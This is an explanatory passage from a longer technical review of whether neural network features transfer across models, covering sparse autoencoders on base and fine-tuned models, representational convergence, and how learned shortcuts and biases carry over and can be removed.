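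An SAE trained on a base language model often works on the fine-tuned version. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) replaced a chat model's activations with a base SAE's reconstruction of them. For Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the chat model predicted text almost as well as with an SAE trained on its own activations. This held only after the researchers left out tokens with unusually large activations, which made up under 1% of the total and came mostly at the start of a text or at line breaks. Training the Mistral SAE on another 5 million tokens fixed this, compared with 800 million to train one from scratch.

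Applying a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on a base model to the fine-tuned model failed for the first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much in fine-tuning. It worked for Gemma 2 9B, where *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that base SAEs did almost as well as SAEs trained on the fine-tuned model itself. *DLM-Scope* (2026) found the same at five of the six layers tested in Dream-7B, a language model that generates text by diffusion. At the deepest layer, the two kinds of SAE gave different results.

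Base SAEs can also still work after many of the model's weights are removed. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), an SAE for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 left 1.1% of the variance unexplained in the original model. Removing half the weights with a careful method raised this to only 2.4%, but removing just the smallest weights raised it to 7.7%.

These tests measure reconstruction and prediction, and both measures can miss important changes. *Llama Scope* (2024) reports that its SAE raised the prediction loss by 0.162 in the base model and by only 0.090 in the fine-tuned one, but warns that the fine-tuned model's tasks may be less sensitive to errors. *Gemma Scope* suggests that fine-tuning mostly changes the strength of old features and adds a few new ones that have little effect on next-word prediction. If so, an SAE trained on the base model could score well but miss the features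 someone wants to find, such as one for refusing harmful requests. Good reconstruction also doesn't show that the old labels are still accurate.

### Do whole representations converge?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as networks become larger and more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some networks learn from images and others from text. One reason they propose is that fewer representations are suitable for many tasks than for a few.

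Their main evidence comes from comparing which items each model represents as similar. Suppose a vision model processes a set of pictures and a language model processes their captions. For each picture, they list the ten pictures with the most similar activations in the vision model. They then list the ten captions closest to its caption in the language model, and count how many pictures on the first list have their captions on the second. Three matches give a score of 0.3, and the final score is the average over all the pictures. In their tests, larger vision and language models had higher scores.

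Part of such a trend can come from how researchers calculate the score. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two with 24 layers each have 576. If researchers report the best pair, the larger models have more chances of a high score. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected for this and for model size by comparing each score with scores obtained after shuffling the items. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the upward trend then largely disappeared for global measures such as CKA, but remained for measures of shared neighbours. Larger models increasingly placed the same items close together, but the distances between those items did not become more alike.

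Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that applying the correction to the best score over many layers can itself remove a trend. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained language models had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, so a high score can come from a shared design. Similarity between trained models is therefore weak evidence of a shared model of reality unless they are compared with untrained ones. The result doesn't refute the hypothesis, which is about how similarity changes as trained models improve. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but accepts that researchers disagree about what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML*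 (2026) objects that the hypothesis needs a stronger account of what determines a representation's content, because without one researchers may mistake chance correlations for shared meaning.

Comparisons with the brain have a similar difficulty. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 brain-imaging studies and concluded that they support the hypothesis, partly because larger models often predict brain activity better. But when one of those studies corrected for the larger models' longer lists of activations, their advantage shrank or reversed.

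Even if neighbours converge, an explanation may not transfer, and it can transfer when they don't converge. In the table of animals, the zebra's nearest neighbour is the lion. If a second network had the same activations, but with the stripe direction stretched to three times its length, the nearest neighbour would be the tiger. A linear map could still convert one network's activations into the other's exactly, and the stripe probe would work in both.

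## What faults can reused features carry, and does inspection find them?

Networks often learn shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but are unrelated to what the label means. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, cite networks that were trained to recognise pneumonia but relied on metal tokens specific to certain hospitals' X-rays. An engineer who reuses a network's features may inherit such a shortcut, even if it is absent from the new data.

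### How a shortcut survives

In the earlier stripe-detector example, fine-tuning on daytime photographs left the weight on the night-time stripe signal unchanged, because that signal was zero in every training photograph. Fine-tuning can leave a harmful weight unchanged for the same reason.

Suppose a linear classifier has a weight of 1 on an animal's shape and a weight of 3 on a yellow square, which happened to appear in many base-task pictures of one class. Training on the target pictures, none of which has a square, raises the shape weight to 2 but leaves the square's weight at 3. An animal with a shape signal of −1 then gets a score of −2, which is correctly negative. Adding a yellow square to the picture changes the score to −2 + 3 = 1, so the classifier gets it wrong.

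Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, make the argument for any linear classifier. For an input x with label y, each training step changes the weights w by a multiple of

(σ(wᵀx) − y) x,

where σ turns the score into a probability. Every change is therefore a multiple of some target input. If there are fewer target inputs than input dimensions, some directions are at right angles to all of them, and the weights along those directions never change.

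A deep network with frozen layers usually gets a new output layer, which removes the old link between the square and its class. But the frozen layers still respond to the square. That response never occurs while the new output layer is being trained, so the layer can't learn to ignore it.

### Planted and natural biases

To test whether a reused network carries over a fault from its original training, Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog pictures, kept the labels unchanged, and trained an 18-layer ResNet on the altered dataset. They then reused the network for other datasets, such as aircraft, food and flowers, with no squares in the training images. They measured how often adding a square made the network misclassify an image it had got right. For comparison, they did the same with a network trained on unaltered ImageNet, since a square can also cause mistakes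 by covering part of the picture.

With frozen features, the square consistently caused more mistakes in the networks whose base data had contained it. Fine-tuning all the weights reduced the effect but didn't remove it. In a further CIFAR-10 test, other network designs seemed more resistant than the ResNet when fully fine-tuned, so the effect that remains after fine-tuning may not be general.

Adding the square to more dog pictures made the original network more sensitive to it, but sensitivity after transfer showed no clear trend. So an engineer can't assume that a shortcut with a weak effect on the base task will be harmless on the target task.

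One remedy is to include the square in the target data, spread evenly over the classes so that it doesn't predict the class. This worked when all the weights could change, but it didn't fully remove the bias when the features were frozen.

Biases that occur naturally were harder to remove. In one experiment, the base network learned to tell old faces from young ones using 4,000 faces of old men, 1,000 of old women, 1,000 of young men and 4,000 of young women. Salman and colleagues then trained it on new faces, with 2,500 in each of the four groups. Even after full fine-tuning, the network was still more sensitive to gender than one whose base data had also been balanced.

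They found similar effects without altering ImageNet. An ordinary ImageNet network associates a chain-like pattern with its "chain-link fence" class. CIFAR-10 has no such class, but laying the pattern over CIFAR-10 pictures shifted the predictions of networks reused from ImageNet heavily towards particular classes. Networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 were unaffected. The same thing happened with a round yellow shape, which ImageNet networks associate with tennis balls.

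The comparison with networks trained from scratch is good evidence that the fault came from ImageNet. But these were fairly small image classifiers, and pasting a fence over a picture is an extreme test. The experiments show that faults can transfer, but they don't show how often this causes mistakes in ordinary use, or how much it affects the much larger models that engineers now reuse. (Fine-tuning can also introduce broad faults of its own, as emergent misalignment shows.)

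### Removing unwanted latents from a classifier

All these tests began with a suspected shortcut. The best evidence that inspection can help when nobody has labelled the shortcut comes from *Sparse Feature Circuits* by Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024). They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses. Gender predicted the label perfectly, so the classifier could fit the training data equally well using either gender or profession.

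1. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of the small language model Pythia-70M.
2. They used SAEs to find the latents that contributed most to the classifier's accuracy. There were 67.
3. They read the general web and book texts that activated each latent most, and checked which predicted words changed when they removed it. They judged 55 latents irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted words associated with women.
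4. They set those 55 latents to zero.
5. As an optional last step, they trained the classifier further on the same biased biographies, with the latents still removed.

The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The table's gender column shows how often the prediction matched the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50% there. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

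| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Classifier that sees only similarity to chosen concepts | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| Remove 55 neurons, chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Remove 55 latents, chosen using balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Remove the 55 latents judged irrelevant | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
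| The same, with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Train on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Choosing latents by human judgment worked at least as well as choosing them by their measured effect on gender predictions. The second approach requires labels that the method is meant to work without. Further training brought the result close to that of a classifier trained on balanced data.

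The comparison with neurons is less convincing because Marks and colleagues used "neuron" for any single coordinate, including coordinates of the residual stream and of the attention and feedforward outputs. A later comparison by Arora and colleagues showed that using feedforward outputs makes neurons look worse than they are. The experiment therefore shows that latents are better than arbitrary coordinates, but not whether they are better than true feedforward neurons.

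The test also covered only one task in a very small model, with a shortcut that people easily recognise. The researchers who judged the latents had designed the test, so they knew that gender was the problem. Finding an unfamiliar shortcut among thousands of latents would be harder.

### SAE probes against ordinary probes

If a sparse autoencoder's latents correspond to the concepts a model uses, a classifier built from a few of them should need less data and be harder to mislead. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball or whether a headline made the front page. The tests were mainly on Gemma 2 9B, with the core ones repeated on Llama 3.1 8B.

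For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two answers and trained a linear probe on them. They compared this probe with five ordinary methods applied directly to the model's activations, including logistic regression (a standard linear probe) and a small neural network.

Kantamneni and colleagues picked the probing method with the highest validation score, as an engineer might, so that test results would not influence the choice. They did this once with only the ordinary methods and once with SAE probes added, then compared the two chosen methods on test data.

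With plenty of balanced data, the engineer would have chosen an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would have fallen slightly. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement with as few as two training examples, or when one answer made up from 5% to 95% of the data. When some training labels were wrong, or the test data differed from the training data, the validation data would have been misleading, so the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did worse on average in both cases.

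A latent with a reasonable label can still have a fault. One latent responded to mentions of living rooms, and it detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On French translations of the same sentences, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the latent didn't respond to the French phrase at all. A person inspecting the latent would have had no reason to reject it as irrelevant.

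They also tried removing irrelevant latents, as Marks and colleagues had done. For each of three tasks, a language model ranked eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were to the task. On two of the tasks, keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the shift, so most of the loss came from relevant latents that didn't generalise.

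### Whether simpler methods can find the same faults

Sparse autoencoders revealed a shortcut in a dataset for telling human writing from text written by ChatGPT. One latent separated the two with an AUC of 0.82 but responded mainly to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. Kantamneni and colleagues then ran an ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it, too, responded most strongly to punctuation. Inspecting the ordinary probe in this way could have revealed the same fault.

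In a second case, a latent for ungrammatical text disagreed with many labels in a well-known grammar dataset, and many of those labels turned out to be wrong. Logistic regression also found such errors, but on sentences relabeled by a vote of three language models, the single latent was considerably more accurate, possibly because it hadn't been fitted to the faulty labels.

These results are strong evidence against using SAE latents as a general replacement for ordinary probes. They don't refute the profession experiment, because its labels couldn't separate profession from gender, while the labels in most of the probing tasks did separate the concept from other things. Inspecting an ordinary probe in the profession experiment might reveal that it responds to gender, but the probe is a single direction, so removing it would also remove the information about profession. Kantamneni and colleagues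 acknowledge that an SAE can split a probe into several features, while an ordinary probe shows only their combined effect.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs do badly when people already know which concept they want to detect or change, but are useful for discovering which concepts matter. For example, a researcher who wants to detect sycophancy can label examples of it and train a probe. If the researcher instead wants to know what makes people click on headlines, there is no known concept to label, but they can check which of an SAE's latents predict clicks.

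They also explain why we should expect SAE probes to underperform on known concepts. The latents are calculated from the model's activations, so they can't add information and usually lose some. With enough labelled data, a probe can gain only a better starting point from them.

The distinction fits the profession experiment, where the researchers looked through the latents without needing a label for gender. It fits the punctuation case less well, because an ordinary probe could also have made that discovery. However, the researchers found the fault using the SAE and only afterwards confirmed that the ordinary probe showed it too. A fault is easier to find when you know what to look for, so a fair test would give each method to people who don't know the answer, which neither study did.

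Results from image models are also mixed. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained linear classifiers on ImageNet, using either a network's last-layer output or SAE latents computed from that output. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from using the latents instead of the output.

| Test images | DINOv2 | CLIP | ResNet |
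|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | +0.6 | +2.2 | −1.9 |
| New photographs | +0.5 | +2.4 | −2.2 |
| Sketches | +1.2 | +0.3 | −3.4 |
| Photographs selected to be difficult | +3.6 | −2.5 | −2.4 |
| Paintings, cartoons and sculptures | −8.8 | −1.8 | −4.1 |

Olson and colleagues conclude that SAEs improve generalisation, but their results support this only for some networks and some kinds of shift. They also say that more careful tuning might have raised the scores of the ordinary classifiers, so poor tuning could account for the smaller gains.

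### Latents that change sign between tasks

Even an accurate label doesn't show whether a latent will help with a new task. In *PULSE*, Hao, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied in-context learning, where a language model picks up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt. Some examples help much more than others, and the researchers looked for SAE latents that indicate which ones.

They took 64 questions from a dataset, tried 32 sets of examples with each, and measured how much each set favoured the right answer. A latent got a positive sign if it tended to be more active with the more helpful of two sets, and a negative sign if less active. For Gemma 2 2B, they kept the 512 latents with the highest scores and the 512 with the lowest. They did this for four datasets: news topics, restaurant reviews, laptop reviews and emotions in conversations.

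Some latents were selected for more than one dataset, and many of these had a positive sign in one dataset and a negative sign in another. The last column of the table shows how often this would happen if each sign were decided by a coin toss.

| Datasets sharing the latent | Latents | Mixed signs | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 497 | 44.1% | 50% |
| Three | 64 | 60.9% | 75% |
| Four | 4 | 75.0% | 87.5% |

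The share of mixed signs rises down the table because more datasets give the signs more chances to disagree, and the last row depends on only four latents. The comparison with coin tosses is more informative, and it shows that the signs agreed only slightly more often than chance. Knowing that a latent was a good sign on one task therefore helps very little in predicting whether it will be a good sign on another.

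One latent, for example, responded to "always has a smile" in a restaurant review and to "feeling great" in a conversation. Examples that activated it tended to be more helpful for restaurant reviews and less helpful for emotions. Both descriptions suggest something like warmth or happiness, but neither reveals this difference.

The signs describe a correlation with how useful the examples are. They don't show that latents cause the model to answer well or badly, so they aren't direct evidence about the effect of removing latents. A latent can also be relevant to several tasks without having the same sign in each. When Hao and colleagues chose examples using latents selected on a different dataset, average accuracy was 76.1%, compared with 77.3% using latents from the same dataset. Their method ignored the signs and measured only how similar two texts were on the selected latents.

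The finding is still a reason to be careful about reusing a list of "bad" latents. A gender latent causes errors in the profession classifier, but the same language model may need it to choose between "he" and "she".

### Retraining only the last layer

An engineer can also deal with a shortcut without inspecting or changing any features. Kirichenko and colleagues found that networks that rely on a shortcut have often learned the right features too, and that the fault is mainly in how the last layer weights them.

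Their main example uses pictures of water birds and land birds pasted onto backgrounds of water and land. In one version, every training picture had the matching background, and the network was only 38.4% accurate on its worst group of test pictures, which included birds on the wrong background. But when the researchers replaced the test pictures' backgrounds with plain grey, worst-group accuracy was 94%, almost as high as for a network trained only on grey backgrounds. The network had features for recognising birds, though some of these may have come from its earlier training on ImageNet.

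The remedy is to train the network as usual, then replace its last layer with a new one trained on a small dataset in which the shortcut does not predict the class. Kirichenko and colleagues used held-out data with equal numbers of examples from every group. They penalised the sum of the absolute values of the new layer's weights, which encourages it to drop irrelevant features, and averaged the weights learned from ten random balanced subsets. The table shows accuracy on the worst group and, in brackets, average accuracy with groups weighted as in the training data. The last column shows results for a leading method that trains the whole network using a group label for every example.

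| Task and shortcut | Before | After | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird type, background | 74.9% (98.1%) | 92.9% (94.2%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| Blond hair, gender | 46.9% (95.3%) | 88.3% (91.3%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| Contradictory sentences, words such as "no" | 65.9% (82.8%) | 74.7% (82.1%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |
| Toxic comments, groups mentioned | 55.6% (92.1%) | 70.1% (87.2%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

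Retraining one layer worked about as well as the method that required far more resources. Average accuracy fell with both, as expected, because the shortcut helps on data that resemble the training set.

This success is consistent with Salman and colleagues' finding that balanced target data couldn't fully remove a bias from frozen features, because the two studies measured different things. A network can classify most pictures in its worst group correctly and still be somewhat more sensitive to the shortcut than a network that never learned it. The new last layer can give the shortcut less weight, but if the frozen features mix the shortcut with useful information, the layer can't remove the shortcut without losing some of that information.

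Retraining the last layer also fails if the network never learned the right feature. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a picture of a car or truck. When each digit always appeared with the same type of vehicle, the network learned too little about vehicles for a new last layer to tell cars from trucks, but it learned enough when the pairing held for 99% of the images.

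ImageNet classifiers tend to go by an object's texture when its texture and shape conflict. Retraining only the last layer on images with altered textures raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21% to 34%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures from 76% to 65%. Training the whole network on the altered images raised the share to 81% and lowered accuracy to 60%.

Later studies have supported the main finding and made the method easier to use. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, Izmailov and colleagues found in 2022 that features from ordinary training were highly competitive with those from methods designed to resist shortcuts, once the last layer was retrained on both. In 2023, Qiu and colleagues removed the need for a balanced dataset by retraining the last layer on held-back training data, with more weight on the examples that the network predicted poorly. This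 can work only if the held-back data include some examples where the shortcut fails, so it couldn't have helped with a training set of only male professors and female nurses.

The profession experiment allows a rough comparison between this approach and inspection. The classifier trained on balanced biographies was 91.9% accurate on its worst group, while removing latents and training further on the biased biographies gave 89.0%. An engineer who knows the shortcut and has balanced data can therefore do slightly better without inspecting latents. Inspection is more useful when such data don't exist, or when nobody yet knows what needs balancing.
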